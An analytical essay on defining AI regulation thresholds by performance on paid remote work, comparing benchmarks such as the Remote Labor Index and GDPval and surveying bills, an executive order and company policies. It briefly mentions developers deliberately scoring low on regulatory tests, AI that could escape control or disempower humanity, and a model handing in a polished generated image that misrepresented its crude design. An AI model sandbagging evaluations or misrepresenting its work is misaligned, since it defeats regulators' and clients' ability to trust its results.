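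The study also considers developers who deliberately score low. It would forbid them to train on the test questions to raise or lower the result. If the regulator got much better performance with the methods a company said it had used, the regulator's score would replace the company's. The study also expects reputation to discourage low scores, since a poor result on a familiar benchmark makes a product look bad to customers. This works only if customers see the score. A company could do badly in a confidential government test and advertise excellent results elsewhere, so a regulator would do well to compare the two.

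A related proposal, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, covers the earlier step of deciding which models are general-purpose. It rates a model in several cognitive domains, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combines the ratings into one measure of generality. Both proposals rely on test questions rather than finished pieces of work.

### A ban defined by human performance

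The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, compares AI directly with people. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say in their summary of the same name that a system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

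The bill would have far heavier consequences than any of the other rules. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Individuals who tried to get round the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and review procedures in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and that its support in Congress was unclear.

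On a literal reading of the summary, the ban could already apply to today's AI, because current models match or outperform people on many written exams across a broad range of subjects. A stricter reader could point to the Remote Labor Index, where even the best system fails to match the professionals on most projects. The wording doesn't specify how many tasks make a broad range, or whether the comparison is with the average adult, a working professional or the best expert in the world, which would set very different thresholds.

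Vagueness of this kind is a serious fault in a criminal law, because American courts can refuse to enforce one that doesn't tell people what it forbids. It is tolerable where an agency issues guidance and the penalty is a modest fine. An earlier Senate bill used similar words where vagueness mattered less, in a definition that mainly guided testers. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes the bill's government testing programme for advanced AI, which would look for systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human performance across "most domains" and potentially modify themselves to escape control.

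A work test could supply the detail that the ban lacks by specifying which humans to compare the system with and what score counts, for example "at least as good as the paid professional on 50% of this task bank". It would also change what the law covers, because a system might do half of all freelance projects without being able to overthrow a government. The ban applies to development as well as use, so a developer would need to know in advance how its system would score.

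### A classified test of hacking ability

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which uses the cyber capabilities of AI models to determine which ones the US government examines before release. It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to work with other officials to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting several other officials.

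The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence.

This measure has a clear advantage over both compute and freelance work, because skill at breaking into computers is very close to the harm that worries the government. But it is narrow, and would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens.

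The main objection is that developers don't know where the threshold is. The agencies had until 1 August to define a covered model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that because the benchmark is classified, a company can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Most of the researchers who train the model have no security clearance, so they can't plan around the threshold.

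Public statements have not cleared this up. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told journalists that the order was meant only for models with a marked increase in cyber capability, not for incremental new versions. The order contains no such limit. A rule based on the size of an increase would also differ from one based on a fixed level, because a company could pass any level through a series of small increases without triggering the first rule.

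Secrecy also allows favouritism. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, with no public standard for challenging the decision. It considers the arrangement effectively licensing, particularly since the Commerce Department used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Reddy reaches a similar conclusion because a developer that doesn't take part loses its say over who gets early access.

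Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because published tasks end up in training data and inflate later scores, but that reason doesn't apply to the pass mark or the scoring method. The government might object that a public threshold would show adversaries which hacking skills it fears, or would help developers stop just short of it. The first objection has some merit for cyber weapons but almost none for remote work such as designing logos or building spreadsheets. For a remote-work trigger, the regulator could therefore keep the task bank private and publish X, the judging rules and a few sample projects, so that companies could roughly test themselves before meeting with it.

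### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic has used a threshold even closer to remote work. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in March 2025 required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would have to protect such a model more strongly against theft and argue in writing that the risks from the model pursuing its own goals had been reduced to an acceptable level.

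Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed the threshold. It first used automated tests of research and engineering tasks, but models came to score so well that the tests were no longer enough to decide. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought the model could fully replace such a researcher.

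This threshold is easy to understand because it describes one junior colleague working from home, and people who know the job are well placed to judge whether a model meets it. But their employer has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't repeat the survey. "Fully automate" is also a demanding standard, since a model that did 95% of the job and failed at the rest would not meet it, even though it might transform the company's research. Measuring the percentage of freelance projects a model can complete would show that progress much earlier. But freelance projects are already defined, so this measure wouldn't show whether a model can choose what to work on and keep going for months, as an employee must.

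A legislature can give thresholds like these some legal force without writing them itself. Amendments to a later California bill, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and to disclose when a model exceeded them. Under such a rule, the company still chooses the test.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

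OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A remote-work trigger would use a narrower version of this standard. For years a great deal of money depended on OpenAI's definition, because Microsoft had invested in the company in return for rights to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI.

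OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally let OpenAI end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Press reports in December 2024 said the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test, which defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. When they revised the contract in October 2025, they required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Some consequences, including the end of OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, would take effect only after the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. Microsoft also secured rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI.

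The companies thus moved the decision to outsiders and made less depend on it. Both steps are sensible when a loosely defined term has large consequences, and a legislature could copy them. It should be more wary of the profit figure. Accountants can audit profit, but it depends on prices, marketing and competition as well as on ability. A remote-work trigger based on what an AI system earned on Upwork would have the same problem, since even a very capable system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away for free.

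### Definitions that move with the frontier

Some performance rules set no fixed level and instead compare each model with other models. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities works this way. The Center for American Progress likewise describes frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A legislature could make such a definition precise by covering any model that scores at least as high on general benchmarks as the best model did a year earlier. If the best system on a work test completed 2.5% of projects one year and 15.8% the next, the law would cover systems that complete at least 2.5% in the second year and at least 15.8% in the third.

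A relative line never goes out of date, and it always applies to a fairly small group of developers. But it can stop covering a model that is still just as dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this in their own scheme, where a model may leave the regulated class when the regulator raises the threshold. A developer's status would also depend on its competitors' progress, which it can't control and may not know about until they release their models. Relative lines suit duties meant to uncover new risks, such as testing a model that can do things no earlier one could. A fixed level is better for dangers that regulators already understand, because a model's help with a bioweapon is no safer when more companies can provide the same help.

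Lawmakers who want to avoid these choices still use proxies. On the day Trump signed his order, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had a draft of a broad federal AI law ready. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model by the familiar 10^26 operations. The developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year, and a separate class of large developers starts at $500 million. A company can check all three figures from its own records before training, without asking an intelligence agency or hiring a judge.

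Licensed private organizations would consider performance later, when they audit each developer and assess how well it detects and reduces catastrophic risk. An auditor could ask for a remote-work score at that stage, when the model exists and someone qualified already has access to it.

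## Tests of AI on paid remote work and their results

An auditor can now choose from at least four tests of AI on remote work. OpenAI built SWE-Lancer, which uses software jobs from Upwork, and GDPval, which covers a wider range of professional work. The other two are the Remote Labor Index and UpBench, which Upwork built. Three of the four came out within about two months of each other in autumn 2025, when the same generation of models was available, but their results differed widely.

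| Test | Work | Human comparison | Result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (February 2025) | 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million | Tests written by engineers, and the choices of the managers who ran the jobs | Best model earned about $400,000 |
| GDPval (September 2025) | 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work | Professionals compare the AI's work with a colleague's, blind | Best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons |
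| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | 240 projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, worth about $144,000 | Judges set the AI's work beside the paid professional's | Best agent completed 2.5% of projects |
| UpBench (November 2025) | More than 300 simple, fixed-price Upwork jobs | Freelancers mark the work against a list of acceptance criteria | Agents completed between 4% and 68% of jobs |

### The Remote Labor Index

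The Remote Labor Index comes closest to what a remote-work trigger would need, because it tests whether an AI agent can finish an entire commission alone. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere, some commissioned for the test. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories, after the team excluded work it could not test in a standard way.

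The median project in the Index took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set represents more than 6,000 hours of work. A few projects took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

In one architecture project, for example, the client has a scanned cadastral plan (an official survey drawing of a property), site photos and measurements. The brief is to produce a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent gets the brief, the client's 12 files and a list of file formats the judges can open. It then works without further instructions and hands in its files.

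When the Center for AI Safety gave this project to three AI models in 2026, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom. The 3D model it submitted with the picture was crude and misshapen, so the picture did not show anything GPT-5.5 had designed. Fable 5 produced the strongest work of the three, but the Center concluded that a client would not accept it as finished.

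Judges mark each project on a three-point scale. A 1 means that the work is worse than the professional's and a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 means that it is as good and a client would accept it, and a 3 means that it is better. Only 2s and 3s count as completed, with no partial credit for near misses. For example, Fable 5 redrew an engagement ring around a differently cut stone much better than earlier models had, but the project counted as a failure because the prongs holding the stone looked careless up close.

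### Four ways of counting success

Mazeika and colleagues define four measures of performance. One, the automation rate, gives every project equal weight. It is easy to explain, but at launch it barely distinguished the agents tested, because each had completed between two and six projects.

The Elo score registers improvement even in work that is still unacceptable, so it could help a regulator forecast when systems will reach X. Judges compare two agents' work on the same project and decide which comes closer to completing it, or which is better if both succeed. A formula from chess converts these judgments into ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The team sets the human professionals' rating at 1,000, so an agent rated 600 would lose to them about ten times out of eleven.

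Dollars earned is the sum of what the professionals charged for the projects that the agent completed, up to a maximum of $143,991.

The fourth measure, autoflation, is the percentage by which AI cuts the cost of getting the whole set of projects done:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) ÷ Σ H

H is what the professional charged for a project, A is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completed it, and Σ is the sum over all projects. If no agent completed a project, A counts as infinite and the formula uses H.

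Suppose a task bank holds three projects, priced at $100, $300 and $600. An agent completes the first for $10 and the second for $40, but fails the third. Its automation rate is 67%, and it has earned $400, or 40% of the total value. The cheapest way to complete all three projects is now $10 + $40 + $600 = $650 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 35%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page from the Scale AI unit that runs the judging, describes a slightly different figure, which averages the percentage saved on each project. Here that average is 59%, because the $100 project counts as much as the $600 one.

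A statute that referred only to "the share of remote work an AI system can do" would leave a court to choose among these four percentages. The simplest form of the model clause most naturally refers to the automation rate. Autoflation is the only one of the paper's four measures that includes the AI's costs, which the clause limits with Y. But it uses the cheapest successful agent for each project, whichever company made it, so it describes the market as a whole. That would suit a law that released money for retraining when AI became cheap enough to displace freelancers. To decide whether one developer owes duties, a regulator would have to calculate autoflation for that developer's system alone.

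AI costs can also be significant. In its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 of computing per project, and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If an agent spent the full $150 on a project for which the professional charged $100, it would cost the client $50 more than the professional, even if its work were perfect.

### A year of results

The published automation rates all fit whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes the progress easier to picture.

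| Date of result | Best system | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) and other early coverage gave Fable 5's July score as 16.1%. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and 16.1% was the share of those 218 that Fable 5 had completed. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center's page now gives 15.8%.

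The gap is small, but it would matter under a law that set X at 15. On the interrupted run, Fable 5 scored above that threshold if the tester ignored the missing projects and below it if the tester counted them as failures. A statute would need a rule for projects that the tester could not run.

By late October, Scale AI listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The first two differ by only one project, so their order means very little. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the November figure comes from comparisons Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. No score seems to be out yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

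Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a lower price per token than the previous version's. The higher-scoring model may therefore cost no more per project, depending on how many tokens it uses.

Hinchcliffe estimates the historical pace at one doubling roughly every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year. He warns against projecting this pace forward, and a second doubling from 41.3% would exceed 100%. The 2026 tests used stronger scaffolds and higher spending caps than the original $30 per project, and nobody has published how much of the gain came from these changes. They can hardly explain most of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, because the Center tested both in the same round, though Fable 5 had a larger budget.

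The pace of improvement is the most important finding for a legislature. If it had set a threshold of 20% in early 2026, when the best agents were completing about 4% of projects, systems would have crossed it by October. Many bills take longer than that to pass and come into force. A threshold of 40% would have been crossed only a few weeks later.

Hinchcliffe points out that the Index covers a restricted sample of projects and that employment involves much that no project brief includes. These results therefore do not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs.

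### GDPval

OpenAI based its GDPval benchmark on the whole economy instead of the freelance market. It took the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product and chose 44 occupations from them whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. A task might be to write a legal brief, prepare a nursing care plan or build an accounting spreadsheet. Each task comes with any files it needs and a deliverable made by a professional. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average.

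Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's deliverable with the human one without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. In the first results, from a subset of 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 38.8%. Two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, so the best model was close to parity with the human professionals.

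Later models scored much higher. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Both results come from OpenAI's own test, though independent experts do the grading.

After that, public GDPval results are less complete. When OpenAI launched its next generation in September 2026, the tables in its *GPT-6 Astra* did not include GDPval. They covered several other tests of professional work, with scores from 41% on internal data-science tasks to 96% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 1,861 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and beat Fable 5 by over 100 points. A 100-point lead means that Opus 5's work would win about 64% of the time against Fable 5's, but it does not show how often either model would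 beat a professional.

A regulator who relied on companies' launch announcements might be unable to compare results over time if developers switched to a harder or more flattering test. A statute could prevent this by requiring the same test and the same human comparison each time.

GDPval also lacks clients who bought the tasks individually, which is one of the things that make freelance work attractive as a legal standard. OpenAI instead estimated each task's value from the time it takes and typical wages in the occupation. A professional in the same occupation judges the work, and may be stricter than a paying client about craft and less concerned with whether the work is good enough for its purpose.

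### Two other tests built from Upwork jobs

SWE-Lancer was an earlier attempt to measure AI by freelance prices. OpenAI took software jobs that a single company, Expensify, had posted on Upwork, at prices from $50 for a small repair to $32,000 for a new feature. In 764 jobs, the model had to write code. Engineers wrote automated tests that operated the finished app as a user would, and the model earned the price of the job only if its code passed. In the other 724, the model acted as a manager and had to pick, from several freelancers' proposals, the one the real manager had chosen.

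The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public part of the test and made the right choice in 44.9% of the management ones. Its total earnings of about $400,000, out of a possible $1 million, overstate its ability because more than half of the money was for choosing among other people's plans. Choosing a plan is much easier than carrying one out, and a model could earn some of that money by guessing.

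Automated tests make software easy to score, and progress in software has been faster than in most other remote work. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer set of software-engineering problems, Scale AI lists Fable 5.1 at 99.1%. The same model completed 17.92% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. If a law had drawn its tasks from software alone, today's leading models would probably have met its threshold at almost any X, even though they still could not complete most of the Index's projects.

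Upwork built UpBench from jobs that clients had already paid for on its platform. The company chose simple, fixed-price jobs under $500 that an AI agent had a reasonable chance of completing. Upwork says such jobs make up less than 6% of what clients spend on the platform. Experienced freelancers broke each job into acceptance criteria and graded the agents' work against them. Completion rates ranged from 4% to 68%, depending on the agent and the kind of work.

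UpBench also tested letting agents try again after feedback from a human expert, which Upwork reported raised completion rates by up to 70%. Upwork makes its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them, but the finding is plausible. It also points to a difference between the Remote Labor Index, where the agent's first submission is final, and ordinary freelance work, where a client who dislikes a first draft can ask for changes.

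### Why the scores disagree

Suppose that in October 2025 a legislature had written a law whose duties would begin once AI did work at least as good as a professional's 50% of the time. The best model was then 2.4 percentage points short of that threshold on GDPval, while the best agent was 47.5 points short on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 would have crossed the threshold on GDPval that December, but no published score on the Index had crossed it by the middle of November 2026. Choosing the Index instead of GDPval would therefore have delayed the duties by at least eleven months.

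The contrast does not depend on which companies' models the testers happened to include. Three OpenAI models have scores on both tests:

| Model | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the GDPval score rose by 32 points, while the Index score rose by two projects out of 240. Both tests rank the three models in the same order, so they may well measure related abilities, with GDPval most sensitive while Index scores were still near zero. Testers did not run the models with identical settings, and three models from one company are too few to convert one score into the other. But legislators can see that a model scoring 70% on GDPval scored 2.5% on the Index.

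Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval deliverables are mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. They have a reason to stress the contrast because they built a rival test, but their own results support it. According to Scale Labs, the early successes on the Index were mostly in a few areas, including report writing and data retrieval, which would fit easily into GDPval. The others were audio tasks, such as sound effects and separating vocals from music, and images such as logos and advertisements, for which the agents could use specialized generators.

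Architecture, animation and product design require an agent to operate specialized software and check the result by eye. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, often at the level of a child's or an amateur's work. Another 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. A model that writes competent reports can fail badly at this work, so its average score depends on how much of each kind of task the test contains.

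The Index also requires the agent to get everything right in the same project. Scale Labs classed 35.7% of the failures as incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early, and 14.8% as inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next. Some projects had more than one fault. If a project requires five outputs and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all five right only about 33% of the time. An agent could therefore seem nearly as good as a professional on single tasks and still fail most projects that combine them.

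Project length probably does not explain why AI agents succeed less often on the Index than on GDPval, even though the average Index project took a person 28.9 hours, about four times as long as the average GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety grouped the Index's projects by how long they had taken the professional, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the work got longer. Agents still could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The pattern is only approximate because each model had at most a few dozen successes, but a legislature still could not make a trigger stricter just by specifying longer projects.

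UpBench shows that results depend heavily on which jobs are selected, even within a single market. Its jobs and most of those on the Index come from Upwork, and its agents were of the same generation as the ones that completed 2.5% or less of the Index. Yet even its lowest reported completion rate is above the Index's best score at launch. Knowing that tasks are "real paid work from Upwork" therefore tells a reader very little about how hard they are.

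The tests also define success differently, so a score of 50% means different things on each. In GDPval's blind comparisons, a second professional of equal skill should score about 50%, or a little more once ties are included. On the Index, the judge knows which work is the professional's and treats it as the reference. Nobody has published the score that a second freelancer would get on the same briefs. It might be 60% or 90%, so a legislature that wants to set X at "human level" on the Index has no figure to use.

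Tests by the research institute Epoch AI illustrate how much partial credit can change a result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% of the available marks on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and reported that none met the institute's standard for an employee.

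A manager would find both results useful, because a draft that earns 65% of the marks may save a colleague several hours, but lawmakers have to choose one as the trigger. If X were 60% of the marks on Epoch's tasks, the duties would already have begun in October, whereas no model that Epoch has tested would have triggered them if the law required it to meet the employee standard.

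## Choosing the tasks and the human standard

Scores differ so much between tests that whoever picks the tasks strongly influences when a remote-work trigger takes effect. The argument for the trigger assumes that jobs on online contracting platforms are a broad sample of remote work. How true that is depends on how "remote work" is defined.

### Three populations of remote work

The narrowest population of tasks is the jobs that clients post on platforms such as Upwork. A wider one is all freelance remote work, including jobs that clients arrange by email with someone they already know. The widest is all work people could do from home on a computer, most of which salaried employees do.

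Platforms handle only a small part of the second population. Upwork, which has more than a million US job posts a year, commissioned an estimate that the market for contingent digital knowledge work (computer work by people who are not permanent staff) will reach $1.3 trillion in 2028. The company expects revenue of $730 million to $750 million in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Even if Upwork kept only a tenth of what its clients spend, they would be spending about $7.5 billion, or 0.6% of the estimated market. Upwork has an interest in a large estimate, but its share would still be small if the estimate were much too high.

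The boundary between the second and third populations is also moving. In Upwork's (2026) survey of 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the US, 38% did some freelance work, up from 28% a year earlier.

For a legal test, the main difference between the three is how much the worker has to know already. A platform client writes for strangers, so the brief has to explain the job. A client who has used the same illustrator for six years can write "like the spring one, but for autumn". Salaried staff depend even more on unwritten knowledge, such as which colleague to ask or what the boss turned down last year. An AI system that does well on platform briefs has shown it can do self-contained work. It might do worse inside a company, or better if it can read the company's files and messages.

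OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, gives further reasons not to treat a freelance score as a forecast for salaried work. AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers want to deal with a person or an institution needs someone to hold accountable. Lower costs can also increase demand enough that employment grows. Judges would not see these effects by comparing two finished files.

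Even on Upwork, much of the work is not a self-contained project. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), a UCLA study of Upwork hiring, reports that 61% of contracts have a fixed price and 39% pay by the hour. An hourly contract can be as self-contained as a fixed-price one, or it can be an open-ended role that resembles a part-time job. Both UpBench and the Remote Labor Index avoid open-ended work.

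Nobody keeps a list of all the remote work in an economy, so a tester cannot draw a random sample from it. A statute can avoid much of this problem by naming a population that can be sampled, such as "jobs that clients paid for in the past year on any platform with over 100,000 contracts", though this is much narrower than "remote work".

### What the Remote Labor Index leaves out

The Remote Labor Index is the broadest test of this kind so far. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and excluded those that did not suit a standard test, which left 43 (the paper's appendix says 45). They posted a job in each remaining category and paid the freelancers they hired an average of $41 for samples of past work. After cleaning and checking about 550 projects, including some from other sources, they kept 240 from 23 categories.

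The exclusions don't all push the score in the same direction. The reasons for them come from the paper, but the effects in this table are estimates based on what current systems do well.

| Excluded work | Examples | Probable effect of the exclusion on AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the client | Tutoring, coaching, customer support | Unclear |
| Teamwork and open-ended roles | Project management | Raises them |
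| Results that take time to appear | Search-engine optimization | Unclear |
| Software that judges can't open in a web browser | Back-end development, desktop applications | Lowers them |
| Writing that AI can often do already | Articles, business writing, advertising copy | Lowers them |
| Most legal work, for privacy reasons | Immigration law, public law | Probably lowers them slightly |

Leaving out back-end development, the programming of the servers and databases behind a website, probably lowers the score because AI agents are strongest at software. But the score is probably raised by leaving out teamwork, since a project manager has to keep track of other people for weeks and respond to what they do.

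Client contact is harder to judge. Chatbots already handle plenty of routine support, but a good tutor has to notice when a student is lost. The rule also changes the projects that remain. The standard instructions tell agents not to ask questions, which makes the test harder for AI, because the original freelancer could have messaged the client. But the team also made the test easier by ensuring that each brief was complete, which real clients often fail to do.

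Search-engine optimization, the work of getting a page to appear higher in search results, may take months to have an effect. An AI system could produce the pages in minutes, and a judge who looked only at the pages would probably overrate them.

Excluding content writing would do the most harm in a law. Mazeika and colleagues dropped it because AI could already do many of these projects, so including them would reveal little. That is sensible for researchers who want a test that leaves AI room to improve, but a law that sampled this way would omit the work where AI has advanced furthest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team had added 24 writing projects and the best agent had completed 18. The top score at launch would have been 24 out of 264, or 9.1%, instead of 2.5%. The same addition would raise Fable 5.2's score only from 41.3% to 44.3%. An exclusion like this matters most while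 scores are low, which is when a cautious legislature would want the trigger to work.

The step from 43 categories to 23 has had less attention. The categories dropped at this step were eligible, but no project from them made it into the final set. The paper's final list includes many kinds of visual and audio work, such as animation, 3D modelling, illustration, interior design and music, but no bookkeeping, financial planning, network administration or virtual assistance. Bookkeeping and administration consist mostly of text and numbers, so their absence probably also lowers the score.

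Mazeika and colleagues call the final set highly representative, and support this with a chart that compares its mix of work with Upwork's. But they estimated Upwork's mix by having a language model classify the names of the platform's categories, so each category counted equally, however many jobs it contained. The Index therefore reflects the mix of Upwork's categories more closely than the mix of its jobs. They acknowledge in the appendix that actual jobs are more heavily weighted towards software.

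The mix of tasks matters more when AI ability varies widely between categories. A hypothetical system that completes 80% of software projects and 20% of all others would score 26% if software made up 10% of the task bank, and 44% if it made up 40%. With X at 40, the share of software alone would decide whether the law applied. A statute should therefore fix the shares, for instance in proportion to what clients spent in each category, and require the tester to publish a score for each category so that anyone could recalculate the total with different shares.

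Overall, the exclusions seem to make the Index harder for AI than a random sample of platform jobs. The Index is probably easier for AI than salaried work, however, because it excludes much of what employees do with other people. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

### Counting projects, dollars or hours

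Once the tester has chosen the projects, the law has to specify how much each one counts. In the first round of Index results, Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 tied at 2.1%, or five projects each, but clients had paid human workers considerably more for Sonnet's five.

| Agent | Projects completed, out of 240 | Dollars earned, out of $143,991 | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.19% |
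| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.89% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.60% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | 0.82% |

A law that set X at 2% of projects would have covered Manus, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Setting X at 0.8% of total value instead would have covered GPT-5 but not Grok 4. GPT-5 was also run with a second scaffold, which let it use a computer through its screen and mouse. It completed only two projects with that scaffold but earned $858, the same amount Grok 4 earned from five.

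Ranking the agents by human hours could produce yet another order. Mazeika and colleagues don't give total human hours for each agent, so the figures in this example are invented. If Grok 4's five projects had taken the freelancers 70 hours and Sonnet 4.5's had taken 50, Grok 4 would lead by hours, trail by dollars and tie by count. Long projects usually cost more, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of price and time, but a correlation of that size still allows many exceptions. For example, a freelancer in Manila and one in Zurich may charge very different amounts for the same ten-hour job.

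Scoring agents by the dollar value of the projects they complete suits a law about lost income, since that value is what freelancers stand to lose. But a few expensive projects can dominate the total. The most expensive project in the Index cost $22,500, or 15.6% of the set's total value. If the threshold X were 15% of total value, an agent could trigger the law by completing only that project. Capping how much any one project can count would prevent this.

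The data on dollars and hours are also less reliable than a simple count of projects. The freelancers reported their own prices and hours, often in round numbers, and some of the prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work. About 5% of projects have no price and 16% have no time, so a score based on value or hours has to exclude them. Most of the projects with known dates are up to five years old, and the team did not adjust the prices for inflation. The supposed advantage of freelance work as a legal standard is that a client actually paid for it, and a regulator could secure that advantage by taking prices from the platform's payment records.

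A count of projects within fixed categories is probably the best measure for a law about general ability, because it doesn't depend on prices or hours and no single project can decide the outcome.

### Why longer jobs are not harder ones

Human hours could also be used to measure how difficult a project is. A popular measure of an AI system's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can reliably complete. The tester groups tasks by how long they take people, fits a curve to the system's success rate, and finds the length at which success drops to a chosen level, often 50%. A legislature might want to set a threshold this way because "a week of professional work" is easier to picture than "40% of a task bank".

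The method works only if success falls as tasks get longer, and the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Index. Suppose a system completes 14% of projects that take under five hours, 15% of those that take five to fifty, and 17% of those that take longer. It is unreliable at every length, so a curve fitted to those figures would give a meaningless time horizon.

A task's length in hours measures how long a person needed, and people are slow at some things computers do quickly. According to the Center, the time-horizon method works better in coding, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. The Center also says the pattern on the Index may change as models improve.

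Oldham's interim rule for California covers systems that can do more than 48 hours of autonomous work on complex tasks. If those are human hours, a model might qualify on long illustration projects while failing one-hour jobs. For a task bank of mixed remote work, the regulator could estimate each project's difficulty from the share of earlier AI systems that failed it, without having to explain why it was hard.

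### How AI changes the market

Even a perfectly representative sample of tasks would not stay representative, because clients change what they buy as AI improves. Some of the best evidence comes from the UCLA study, in which Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored the exposure of each freelancer's field based on the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less at the same quality. Then they compared how hiring changed in more and less exposed fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

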